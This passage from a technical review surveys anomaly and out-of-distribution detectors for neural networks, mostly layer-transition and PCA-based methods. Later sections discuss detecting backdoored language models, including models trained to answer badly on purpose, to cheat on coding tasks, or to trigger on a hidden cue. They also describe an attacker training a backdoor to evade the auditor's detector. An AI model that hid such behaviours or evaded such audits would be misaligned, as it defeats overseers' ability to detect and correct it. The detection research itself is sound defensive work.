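Computing the full table takes a lot of computation, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the sum. They draw two random vectors v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculate (wᵀJₗv)². Averaging this over many draws approximates the sum, because the products of different entries cancel and only the squared entries remain. They average 50 draws per step. One version of the score averages φₗ over all layers, and the other uses only the last step between layers.

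A layer's output can change sharply around an input without producing a large prediction residual, and vice versa. Suppose a layer doubles its input u on normal data, and a regressor has learned to do the same. If the layer outputs 2u + 5 around some anomalous input, the squared residual is 25, but the slope is still 2, so BLOOD does not detect the anomaly. Around another input, the layer's slope might be 10 while its output at that exact point equals 2u. The residual is then zero, but the squared slope is 100 instead of the usual 4.

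BLOOD's score also reflects the response to random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the steepest direction. Suppose a step with 768 features normally has a slope of 1 in every direction, which gives a score of 768. If the slope in one direction rises to 10, an attacker can exploit it, but the score rises only to 867. Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD on unfamiliar text, not on attacks.

Tests of BLOOD, a detector that needs no training data, used two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, fine-tuned on eight text-classification datasets. Sentences from a large general corpus served as out-of-distribution data. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the better version of BLOOD beat the six other detectors that need no training data. Mahalanobis distance, which needs training data, beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16.

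BLOOD did better on more complex classification tasks. To test whether complexity was the cause, Jelenić and colleagues reduced three of the datasets to two classes each and fine-tuned the models again. The table gives AUROCs for the last-step version of BLOOD and for softmax confidence.

| Dataset and model | BLOOD, all classes | BLOOD, two classes | Confidence, all classes | Confidence, two classes |
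|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, RoBERTa | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.702 | 0.897 |
| Patents, ELECTRA | 0.967 | 0.717 | 0.786 | 0.932 |
| Amazon reviews, RoBERTa | 0.932 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.933 |
| Amazon reviews, ELECTRA | 0.917 | 0.907 | 0.877 | 0.962 |
| Film genres, RoBERTa | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.781 |
| Film genres, ELECTRA | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.738 | 0.880 |

BLOOD got worse in five of the six cases, though three of the drops were small (0.05 in one case and at most 0.01 in the other two), while softmax confidence improved in all six. Jelenić and colleagues attribute this to how much the model has to change during fine-tuning. In their explanation, a simple task mainly changes how the model processes familiar text, while a complex one also makes its layer-to-layer transformations of unfamiliar text less smooth, which makes that text easier to detect.

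Every detector was weak on near-OOD text. When half of the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts were used as OOD data, BLOOD's AUROC was about 0.62 with both RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Softmax confidence did better with RoBERTa (0.69) and about the same with ELECTRA (0.63). When the task stayed the same but the subject changed from film reviews to Yelp reviews, BLOOD scored 0.63 with RoBERTa and 0.59 with ELECTRA, higher than all the other detectors, including Mahalanobis distance.

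### Transitions between sparse features

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) comes closer to predicting one layer from another. Its detector is meant for companies that want an assistant to answer only certain kinds of requests. The detector learns from examples of permitted text and flags anything else.

The detector first simplifies each layer's features with a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in this case of about 16,000 learned features. Many of these features match a recognizable topic, such as company acquisitions. For each layer, the method works as follows:

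1. Encode every token's vector with the layer's autoencoder.
2. Average the results over all tokens in the text.
3. Remove features that are active in a large share of general text.
4. Keep the ten strongest remaining features and discard their strengths.

Each text becomes a sequence of sets, one per layer, each containing ten active features. Shaheen and Mendelson tried three ways to learn which sets normally follow one another. The default, a Markov model, counts how often feature j is active in one layer when feature i was active in the layer before. Hierarchical temporal memory, a sequence learner inspired by the cortex, uses longer histories. Its score is the share of active features it failed to predict. The third is an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads the layers in order and predicts the next set.

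For the Markov model, let C(i, j) be the number of training texts in which i was followed by j, and N(i) the sum of C(i, j) over all j. With D features in the dictionary and a small constant α, the estimated probability is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD).

The constant keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. Each step's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all 100 pairs of active features, and the text's score is the average of its step scores.

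For example, suppose α is 1, D is 16,384 and feature i was active in 1,000 training texts, each with ten active features in the next layer. Then N(i) is 10,000. A next-layer feature that was active in 800 of those texts has a probability of 801/26,384, or about 0.03, and contributes 3.5 to the average. A feature that was active in none of them contributes 10.2.

This score depends on how common each feature is as well as on the transitions between layers. If feature j is active in 80% of training texts, it gets a low score after feature i even if the two are unrelated. A text can therefore score high because its features are rare in each layer, even if the transitions between them are normal. Dividing p(j | i) by the overall frequency of j would isolate the relation between layers.

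To find out whether transitions add anything, Shaheen and Mendelson ran a simpler test that records only whether a feature or combination of features occurred in the training texts, not how often. They listed all features seen at each layer in those texts and counted how many of a new text's features were on the list. They then did the same for pairs of features from two consecutive layers and for triples from three.

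| Listed items | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.845 | 44.5% |
| Pairs from consecutive layers | 0.916 | 39.0% |
| Triples from consecutive layers | 0.913 | 40.5% |

Pairs of features from different layers work better than single features, and triples work no better than pairs. But any pair is more specific than a single feature, even when both features come from the same layer. The comparison doesn't include same-layer pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from crossing layers.

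The choice of predictor made little difference. On AG News, a set of news stories in four topics, the Markov model had an average AUROC of 0.919, temporal memory 0.912 and the LSTM 0.910. The sparse encoding mattered much more. When Shaheen and Mendelson gave temporal memory the 32 strongest raw activations of each layer instead of sparse features, the AUROC fell to 0.753. With 32 sparse features, the AUROC was 0.906, so the larger number of features does not explain the drop.

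With 128 sparse features per layer, temporal memory's AUROC fell to 0.5. Shaheen and Mendelson think it had come to predict every transition. But they report an average anomaly score of 1.0, which by their definition would mean that it predicted none of the active features. Either way, it gave normal and unfamiliar texts the same score.

The main tests use Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to compare the Markov model with a likelihood-ratio detector. The detector uses a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on normal text and flags any text that fine-tuning has not made more probable.

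| Normal text | OOD text | Transitions, AUROC | Likelihood ratio, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| One AG News topic | The other three topics | 0.920 | 0.765 |
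| Requests to an assistant (ROSTD) | Requests outside its scope | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| Five kinds of request (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests of no listed kind | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The first four rows are far-OOD tests, on which the likelihood ratio is almost perfect. Of these four tests, transitions do worst on full film reviews, with an FPR95 of 62%. These reviews are closer in length to newsgroup posts than single sentences are, so text length may make the other three tests easier.

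In the near-OOD tests, transitions win clearly on AG News but lose clearly on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the failure to a dictionary too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow kinds of request. Gemma 2 9B did better than the 2B model on CLINC150, reaching 0.836, but worse on the other three near-OOD datasets.

When business news was the normal topic, the OOD articles that the detector accepted most readily were technology stories about profits and takeovers, so many of the errors come from articles that belong to both topics. The paper's explanation in terms of features is less convincing, because it lists the transitions with the highest −log p. Those transitions raised an article's score, so they don't explain why the score was low.

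The tests also don't include a distance score calculated from the same features. Such scores matched the tuned lens and beat BLOOD almost everywhere, so the results on AG News don't yet show that transitions detect anything a distance score would miss.

### Models trained to err in certain contexts

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for a different kind of anomaly, in which a model answers a familiar question in an unusual way. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The questions covered subjects including arithmetic, city populations, science and sentiment.

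The detectors were fitted to easy questions with a few of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names, and the detectors had to flag the prompts with Bob-like names. In an earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob, a detector could succeed by recognizing the name. Adding names made most of the tasks harder.

The simplest detectors used activations, the vectors inside the model. Others used attributions, estimates of how much replacing an attention unit's output with its average would change the answer. "Probe shift" applied the same idea to a small model trained to predict the answer from an intermediate layer. Johnston and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows, which are networks that convert a complicated distribution into a simple one. The table gives average AUROCs over the tasks.

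| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse features, number not seen in training | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, probability density | – | 0.581 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
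| Change in answer after rephrasing | 0.506 | – |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy has an advantage because it also uses the unlabelled test data. It gives extra weight to directions in which the test data varies more than the training data.

Results differed far more between tasks than between the better methods. Squaring numbers was the easiest task, with an average AUROC across all detectors of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.97 for Llama. The hardest tasks were sentiment for Mistral (0.49) and science questions for Llama (0.42). On city populations, the average was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

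Some of the failures have simple explanations. Nearly all the easy science questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even the normal test questions were unlike the training data. On three tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection there was still close to chance.

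Most detectors based on activations also drew the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count of new sparse features. These AUROCs depended mainly on how far apart the average activations for the two groups of names were. Results from attributions were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60, and detectors using attributions sometimes did slightly better than chance where those using activations failed.

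EleutherAI, which ran these tests, also used Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images in a side experiment. The AUROC was about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but no better than chance on one trained to resist attacks. This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's expectation that detectors designed for undefended networks would fail on robust ones. After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI gave this line of research a lower priority.

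### Comparing two models instead of two layers

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also look for hidden behaviours, but use a second language model as the predictor. An auditor receives a suspect model that may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match the suspect's at every layer. The auditor then scores a new prompt by adding up, over the layers, the difference between the two models' activations at the last token.

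Rojas's student–teacher detector for images uses the same principle. The second model is as large as the suspect model and could in principle reproduce the backdoor too, but the ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, so it never learns the hidden behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts each and ranked the groups by average score. One model was trained to quote the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could therefore use the ranking to get close to it.

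They rated the rankings on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour all came first. The table shows results for the score that compares only the directions of the activation vectors.

| Hidden behaviour | Suspect models | Rating | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
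| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect result for cheating is based on a single relevant group. The suspect model had also received almost all of its extra training on graded tasks, so the method may have detected that training rather than the cheating. For DeepSeek, one of the two models tested for censorship, the ranking was hardly better than random.

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains the backdoor while keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. In the Harry Potter example, this made the backdoor much less reliable. With the mildest setting on a mixture of ordinary and near-trigger prompts, the backdoor responded to 48% of triggers instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st. With the strongest setting, the response rate fell to 13% and the group to 86th. They take this as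 evidence that the signal is hard to suppress without damaging the backdoor. But an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who checks only the top ten groups would then miss it.

### Which methods predict deep features from early ones

| Method | What it predicts | From what | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | The final output | One layer's vector | How unusual the path of predictions is |
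| BLOOD | Nothing | – | How steep the steps between layers are |
| Sparse-feature transitions | The next layer's active features | Active features in earlier layers | How unexpected the active features are |
| EleutherAI's probes | The model's answer | One layer's vector | How unusual the predictions or attributions are |
| Activation matching | Another model's activations | The prompt | The prediction error |

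Only sparse-feature transitions predict deeper features from earlier ones and score how badly the prediction fits. The Markov model predicts just one layer ahead, so a change that builds up gradually over a language model's layers could look normal at every step. Layer Regression has the same weakness when its input layers are late. The LSTM uses all the earlier layers but still predicts only the next one, and neither predictor accounts for feature strength.

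The maps needed for a closer equivalent of Layer Regression already exist. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fits a linear map from every layer to every later one in a 48-layer GPT-2 model and a 24-layer BERT. These maps approximate the later layers better than copying the earlier vector does, especially in BERT, where copying fails between most layers. The paper uses the maps to interpret and shorten the models' computation, not to detect anomalies, but a detector could set a threshold based on their errors on normal text.

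## Detectors that project features onto a learned basis

A linear map from early to deep features, like those in *Jump to Conclusions*, captures how the two vary together on normal data. Projection detectors apply similar linear algebra to a single layer, usually the last one before classification. They learn which directions normal feature vectors lie along and score a new vector by how much of it falls outside those directions. Most of their tests use unfamiliar images, the kind of anomaly that the theory behind Layer Regression does not cover.

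### Principal components and the subspace residual

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. Let h₁, …, h_N be the feature vectors of N normal inputs and μ their mean. The covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

contains the variance of each feature on its diagonal, and its other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. An eigenvector of C is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Cv = λv. If v has length 1, the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. PCA ranks them by eigenvalue and keeps the first k as the columns of a matrix V.

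The detector scores a new feature vector h in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean to get h − μ.
2. Project the result onto the kept directions, which gives VVᵀ(h − μ).
3. Measure the length of what is left, e(x) = ‖(h − μ) − VVᵀ(h − μ)‖.

This length is the size of the subspace residual. In *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept 256 of the 2,048 directions for ResNet-50, which covered about 90% of the variance. Vectors from normal images vary little in the other 1,792 directions, so one would expect unfamiliar images to have larger residuals.

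In practice, the residuals of normal and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report an average AUROC of 0.575 for this score, hardly better than guessing. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four OOD datasets: iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places.

### Why the length of the feature vector matters

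Guan and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the residual into two factors. If θ is the angle between h − μ and its projection, then

e(x) = ‖h − μ‖ · sin θ.

As expected, the angle tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. But the feature vectors of normal images lie further from the mean, which increases their residuals and offsets the smaller angle. Guan and colleagues estimate that the average squared distance from the mean is at least 393 for ImageNet, and at most 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN, 334 for Places and 388 for Textures. They do not explain why unfamiliar images produce less varied features.

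To see how this reverses the ranking, suppose there are two features and PCA keeps only the first axis. The residual is then the size of the second coordinate.

| Input | Centred vector | Residual | Length | Residual ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (3, 1) | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| OOD | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.62 |

The plain residual rates the normal input as more suspicious. Dividing by the length leaves sin θ, which ranks the two correctly.

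The published score divides by the length of the original vector h instead of the centred one, which can undo part of the benefit. If the mean in the example is (5, 0), the original vectors are (8, 1) and (6, 0.8), and their scores are 0.124 and 0.132. The order is still right, but the scores are close. With a mean of (10, 0), the scores are 0.077 and 0.073, and the order is wrong again.

Guan and colleagues found that their normalized residual r still separates the groups only weakly, so they use it to correct the energy score, log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ), where lⱼ is the logit of class j. The energy score is usually high for familiar images. Multiplying it by 1 − r raised the average AUROC on the same network and datasets from 0.862 to 0.888. The improvement was largest on Textures (0.860 to 0.926) and small on iNaturalist (0.900 to 0.911).

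Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before PCA helps far more. In tests by Fang and colleagues, this change alone raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.839. They attribute the difference to the centring step, which subtracts the mean of the normal data, μ, from vectors that may be much shorter. A vector that points the same way as μ but is half as long becomes −μ/2 after centring, so its residual depends on whether the kept directions include μ. If all vectors have length 1, the detector compares only their directions.

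### When normal features lie on a curved surface

PCA can describe only flat subspaces. Suppose normal feature vectors form a circle of radius 1 around the origin. They vary equally in both directions, so PCA finds no low-variance direction. A vector at the centre of the circle therefore has no residual, even though no normal vector is near it. If we add a third feature equal to the squared distance from the origin, its value is 1 for every normal vector and 0 at the centre. PCA on the three features finds a direction with no variance, and the central vector has a residual of 1.

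Kernel PCA generates such extra features automatically. Fang and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. Choose 2,048 training images as landmarks.
3. Replace each vector z by its similarities to the landmarks, exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²), and correct for the overlap between landmarks.
4. Apply PCA to the new vectors and use the length of the residual as the score.

The choice of landmarks strongly affects performance. On ResNet-50, the AUROC was 0.872 with randomly chosen training images, 0.838 with those that had the highest energy scores, and 0.910 with those that had the lowest. Fang and colleagues argue that low-scoring images lie near the edge of the normal data, where a detector needs the most detail. The method took 0.2 milliseconds per image and 83 MiB of memory, while a search for the nearest of all 1.28 million training images took 16 milliseconds and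 about 20 GiB.

The advantage held only partly on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where the same version of kernel PCA had an average AUROC of 0.889, slightly below Mahalanobis distance (0.907). The parameter γ also needs careful tuning. If it is very large, all vectors are treated as dissimilar and PCA finds no structure, while a very small γ makes the method approach ordinary PCA.

### Combining the residual with the logits

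A subspace residual ignores which class an image resembles. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds this information by treating the residual as evidence for an extra class, "none of the above". It multiplies the residual's length by a constant α to get a virtual logit, appends this to the real logits and applies softmax. The probability of the extra class is the anomaly score. α is chosen so that the virtual logit and the largest real logit have the same average over training images.

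Ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by

α‖residual‖ − log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ),

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score. For a typical normal image, the two terms might both be 10, so the extra class has a probability of 0.5. An unfamiliar image with a virtual logit of 12 and an energy score of 8 would get 0.98. A score of 0.5 is therefore no sign of trouble, and an engineer still has to set the threshold on normal data.

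Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on ViT-B/16, which was also trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. The table gives average AUROCs over four OOD datasets.

| Score | BiT | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.785 | 0.949 |
| Subspace residual | 0.841 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.866 | 0.960 |
| ViM | 0.909 | 0.962 |

The combination did better than either of its parts on both networks. On BiT, ViM scored 0.989 on Textures but 0.893 on iNaturalist, where two other detectors beat it. Wang and colleagues suspect ViM scored lower on iNaturalist because its images have the smallest residuals of the four datasets, with an average length of 4.65 against 8.16 for Textures.

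ViM was still competitive on a ViT in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), with an average AUROC of 0.893 and an FPR95 of 36.0%, although its AUROC was only 0.707 on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD dataset. The paper's own method, which uses features from a sparse autoencoder, had the best average on both the ViT and a ResNet-50. Its basis is a large learned dictionary instead of a few orthogonal directions.

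### Choosing directions by their effect on the answer

PCA ranks directions by how much the features vary along them, but a direction with high variance may hardly affect the classifier's prediction. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) instead rank directions by their effect on the logits. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the weight matrix W of the linear head, which gives a set of perpendicular input directions and the factor by which W stretches each one. The paper calls directions with large factors "decisive" and the rest "insignificant".

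A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Another direction raises all the logits equally, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Training does little to constrain the features along these directions, and Zöngür and colleagues argue that these directions therefore retain information about the input that is useful for detection.

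ActSub splits each feature vector into its decisive and insignificant parts, setting the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images. The score for the insignificant part is its average cosine similarity to the most similar vectors in a 10% sample of the training data. The score for the decisive part is the energy score after activation shaping, which alters features before the network computes the logits. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large values. ActSub raises one of the two scores to a power tuned on validation data, then multiplies it by the other.

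Zöngür and colleagues also tested the insignificant-part score with different ways of choosing the directions, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Directions used | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance (PCA) | 0.641 | 0.716 |
| The same, plus the direction that raises all logits equally | 0.657 | 0.906 |
| No effect on the logits | 0.664 | 0.922 |
| Little or no effect on the logits (SVD) | 0.675 | 0.927 |

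Most of PCA's disadvantage on far-OOD images comes from one direction, the one that raises all logits equally. It overlaps strongly with the direction in which normal features vary most, so PCA assigns it to the subspace of normal variation and removes it from the residual. On near-OOD images, the insignificant directions help little, however one chooses them. The full method reached 0.842 there, almost entirely because of the decisive part.

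Several of these methods have results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 0.575 | 84% |
| PCA residual, vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.839 | 58% |
| ViM | 0.858 | 62% |
| ActSub, insignificant part only | 0.899 | 44% |
| Kernel PCA | 0.910 | 38% |
| ReAct with energy, no projection | 0.930 | 31% |
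| SCALE, another shaping method, no projection | 0.957 | 20% |
| Normalized PCA residual with ReAct | 0.958 | 19% |
| ActSub with SCALE | 0.967 | 15% |
| Kernel PCA with ReAct | 0.968 | 15% |

Activation shaping accounts for much of the performance of the best three detectors. ActSub raises SCALE's AUROC by only 0.01, though it cuts the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution from 20% to 15%.

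### Gradients and maps across layers

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) applies PCA to gradients instead of features. The gradient measures how much the network's output for an image would change if each weight changed slightly. In well-trained classifiers, images of the same class have similar gradients, so the gradients of normal images lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes.

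The full covariance matrix of the gradients would have one row and one column per weight. GradPCA avoids computing it by averaging the gradients within each class and applying PCA to the averages, which for 100 classes requires only a 100 × 100 matrix. For a new input, it subtracts the overall mean from the gradient g and computes

s(x) = ‖projection of g‖ / ‖g‖.

This is the cosine of the angle θ, so a low value marks an anomaly. The score uses the angle because Guan and colleagues found it more informative than the size of the residual.

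On CIFAR-100 with a pretrained ResNetV2-50, GradPCA had an average AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.954 for kernel PCA, 0.926 for the method of Guan and colleagues and 0.907 for Mahalanobis distance. GradPCA's strength is its consistency, and it had the best average over six benchmarks, which paired CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with two networks each. Seleznova and colleagues also found that methods based on regular patterns in normal features, including GradPCA and Mahalanobis distance, do best on networks pretrained on large general datasets, while confidence scores are more competitive on networks trained from scratch.

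The gradient contains some information about how layers relate. If a layer computes y = Wa, the gradient of an output f with respect to W is (∂f/∂y)aᵀ, the product of the output's sensitivity to y and the layer's input a. Two inputs with the same features at one layer can therefore have different gradients if the later layers respond differently. However, GradPCA does not measure whether early features predict deep ones.

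Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, compare layers more directly. Their method, MACS, applies SVD to the weights of several layers and processes an image as follows:

1. At each layer, project the input onto the leading singular directions of the layer's weights.
2. Work out how strongly the shortened vector belongs to each of several clusters found in the training data.
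3. Convert the cluster memberships into class probabilities, using how often each class occurred in each cluster during training.
4. Stack the probabilities from all layers into a map and compare it with the typical map for the class that the network predicted.

An image that resembles one class in the early layers and another in the deep ones produces an unusual map. MACS is similar in principle to deep k-nearest neighbours, but it stores clusters instead of all the training images. Unlike a subspace residual, MACS keeps the leading directions and discards the rest, so it misses anomalies that appear only in the discarded directions. The discarded directions have little effect on the layer's output, at least for changes of ordinary size.

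Capelli and colleagues use the same score to detect unfamiliar images, attacks and ordinary misclassifications. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and uses a fraction of the computation.

### Scaling the residual by its normal spread

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) uses a small autoencoder to compress feature vectors to 128 numbers and rebuild them, then applies the covariance scaling described earlier, rᵀΣ⁻¹r, to the residuals. The scaling divides the squared residual in each principal direction by the normal variance in that direction. The method is post-hoc and needs no class labels.

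Di Salvo and colleagues tested MaRS on medical images, using features from a small vision transformer. For tissue samples, they collected images from other scanners, near-OOD images from other cancers and species, and far-OOD images from unrelated medical tests. The normal chest X-rays came from adults and the anomalous ones from children. The normal and anomalous skin images showed different types of lesion. The table gives AUROCs. Mahalanobis++ is Mahalanobis distance on vectors scaled to length 1.

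| Test | Autoencoder, plain residual | PCA residual | Mahalanobis++ | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, other scanners | 0.865 | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| Tissue, near-OOD | 0.778 | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Tissue, far-OOD | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.927 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| Skin lesions | 0.509 | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.592 |
| Average | 0.816 | 0.850 | 0.853 | 0.860 |

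Scaling raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860 and lowered its FPR95 from 51% to 43%. The two methods differ only in their score, so the comparison isolates the effect of scaling. But the simple PCA residual already reached 0.850 without scaling, so part of the gain only makes up for the autoencoder's weaker performance without scaling.

To find out why scaling helps, Di Salvo and colleagues examined the residuals of the tissue images. Fewer than a third of the directions contained over 90% of the variance of normal images. In each direction, they divided the average squared deviation of OOD images by that of normal images. This ratio was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the others.

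A simplified calculation shows how much such a pattern can matter. Suppose the residuals are Gaussian and independent along 100 directions, with a variance of 10 in 30 of them and 0.4 in the other 70. The 30 directions then contain 91% of the variance. Suppose also that anomalies have the usual variance in those 30 directions and 1.64 times the usual variance in the other 70.

| Score | Normal average | Normal standard deviation | Anomalous average | Shift in standard deviations |
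|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 328 | 78 | 346 | 0.2 |
| Scaled | 100 | 14 | 145 | 3.2 |

In the plain score, random variation in the 30 noisy directions hides the change in the other 70. The scaled score gives all 100 directions equal weight, which makes the change easier to detect. Real gains are smaller because engineers have to estimate the variances, and because anomalies usually affect the noisy directions too. Di Salvo and colleagues measured the factor of 1.64 on far-OOD images, where even the plain residual was almost perfect, and the factor may be different for harder cases.

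MaRS has only a small advantage over Mahalanobis++ (0.860 against 0.853), and the reported significance test overstates the evidence for it. The test pairs the results of three training runs on each of five datasets. Since Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in all three runs on a dataset, the 15 pairs represent only five independent comparisons, and MaRS narrowly lost two of them.

The two scores are unsurprisingly close. A purely linear autoencoder learns the same subspace as PCA, and scaling its residual would give the part of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance that comes from low-variance directions. The comparison does not include a PCA residual with the same scaling, which would show what the nonlinear autoencoder contributes.

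How well scaling works also depends heavily on the features. MaRS performed worse after the transformer's final normalization step, which evens out the variances that the method relies on, while its competitors improved. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz likewise found that the performance of Mahalanobis-style detectors varies widely between pretrained networks. Adding logits can also make detection worse. On the medical images, ViM's average AUROC was only 0.574, far below that of the PCA residual alone, because the classifier's confidence was a poor guide to whether an input was unfamiliar.

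### Joining early and deep features

A detector that uses only the final features cannot recover evidence that the network has discarded. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in classifiers trained on images from a single domain. Training compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. Scores based on distance or logits then lose sensitivity.

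PCA can also detect a mismatch between layers if we first join the early and deep features into one vector. For the earlier example of two standard features u and h with a correlation of 0.9, the covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.1. Normal inputs therefore vary a lot along the first direction, where both features rise together, and very little along the second, where one rises as the other falls.

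The point (1, −1) lies entirely along the weak direction. Its residual has length √2, about 4.5 times the normal standard deviation of √0.1. PCA on the deep feature alone would miss this point. The table divides the squared component in each direction by that direction's eigenvalue.

| Point (u, h) | Strong direction | Weak direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
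| (3, 2.7) | 8.55 | 0.45 | 9 |

The sums equal the combined scores from the probability decomposition for the same three points. The weak direction alone behaves much like a prediction residual, since it flags (1, −1) and accepts (3, 2.7).

The same connection holds for any number of features. Let u and h now be centred vectors with covariance matrices C_u and C_h. Let C be the covariance matrix of the joined vector z = (u, h), and let r = h − Bu be the residual of the best linear prediction, with covariance C_r. If these matrices are invertible, then

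zᵀC⁻¹z = uᵀC_u⁻¹u + rᵀC_r⁻¹r.

The left side is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the joined features. The first term on the right is the same distance for the early features alone, and the remaining term is the score of a linear version of Layer Regression with covariance scaling. A distance score on the deep features alone, hᵀC_h⁻¹h, does not include this remaining term.

Without scaling, joint PCA and prediction treat the early features differently. In the example, the weak direction measures (u − h)/√2, which weights both features equally, while the prediction residual is h − 0.9u. If we multiply u by 10 before joining the features, the eigenvalues become 100.81 and 0.19, and the weak direction measures almost exactly h − 0.9u, with nearly the same variance as the residual. The difference disappears as the factor grows, so linear prediction is a limiting case of joint PCA, in which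 the early features have so much weight that the entire mismatch is attributed to the deep ones.

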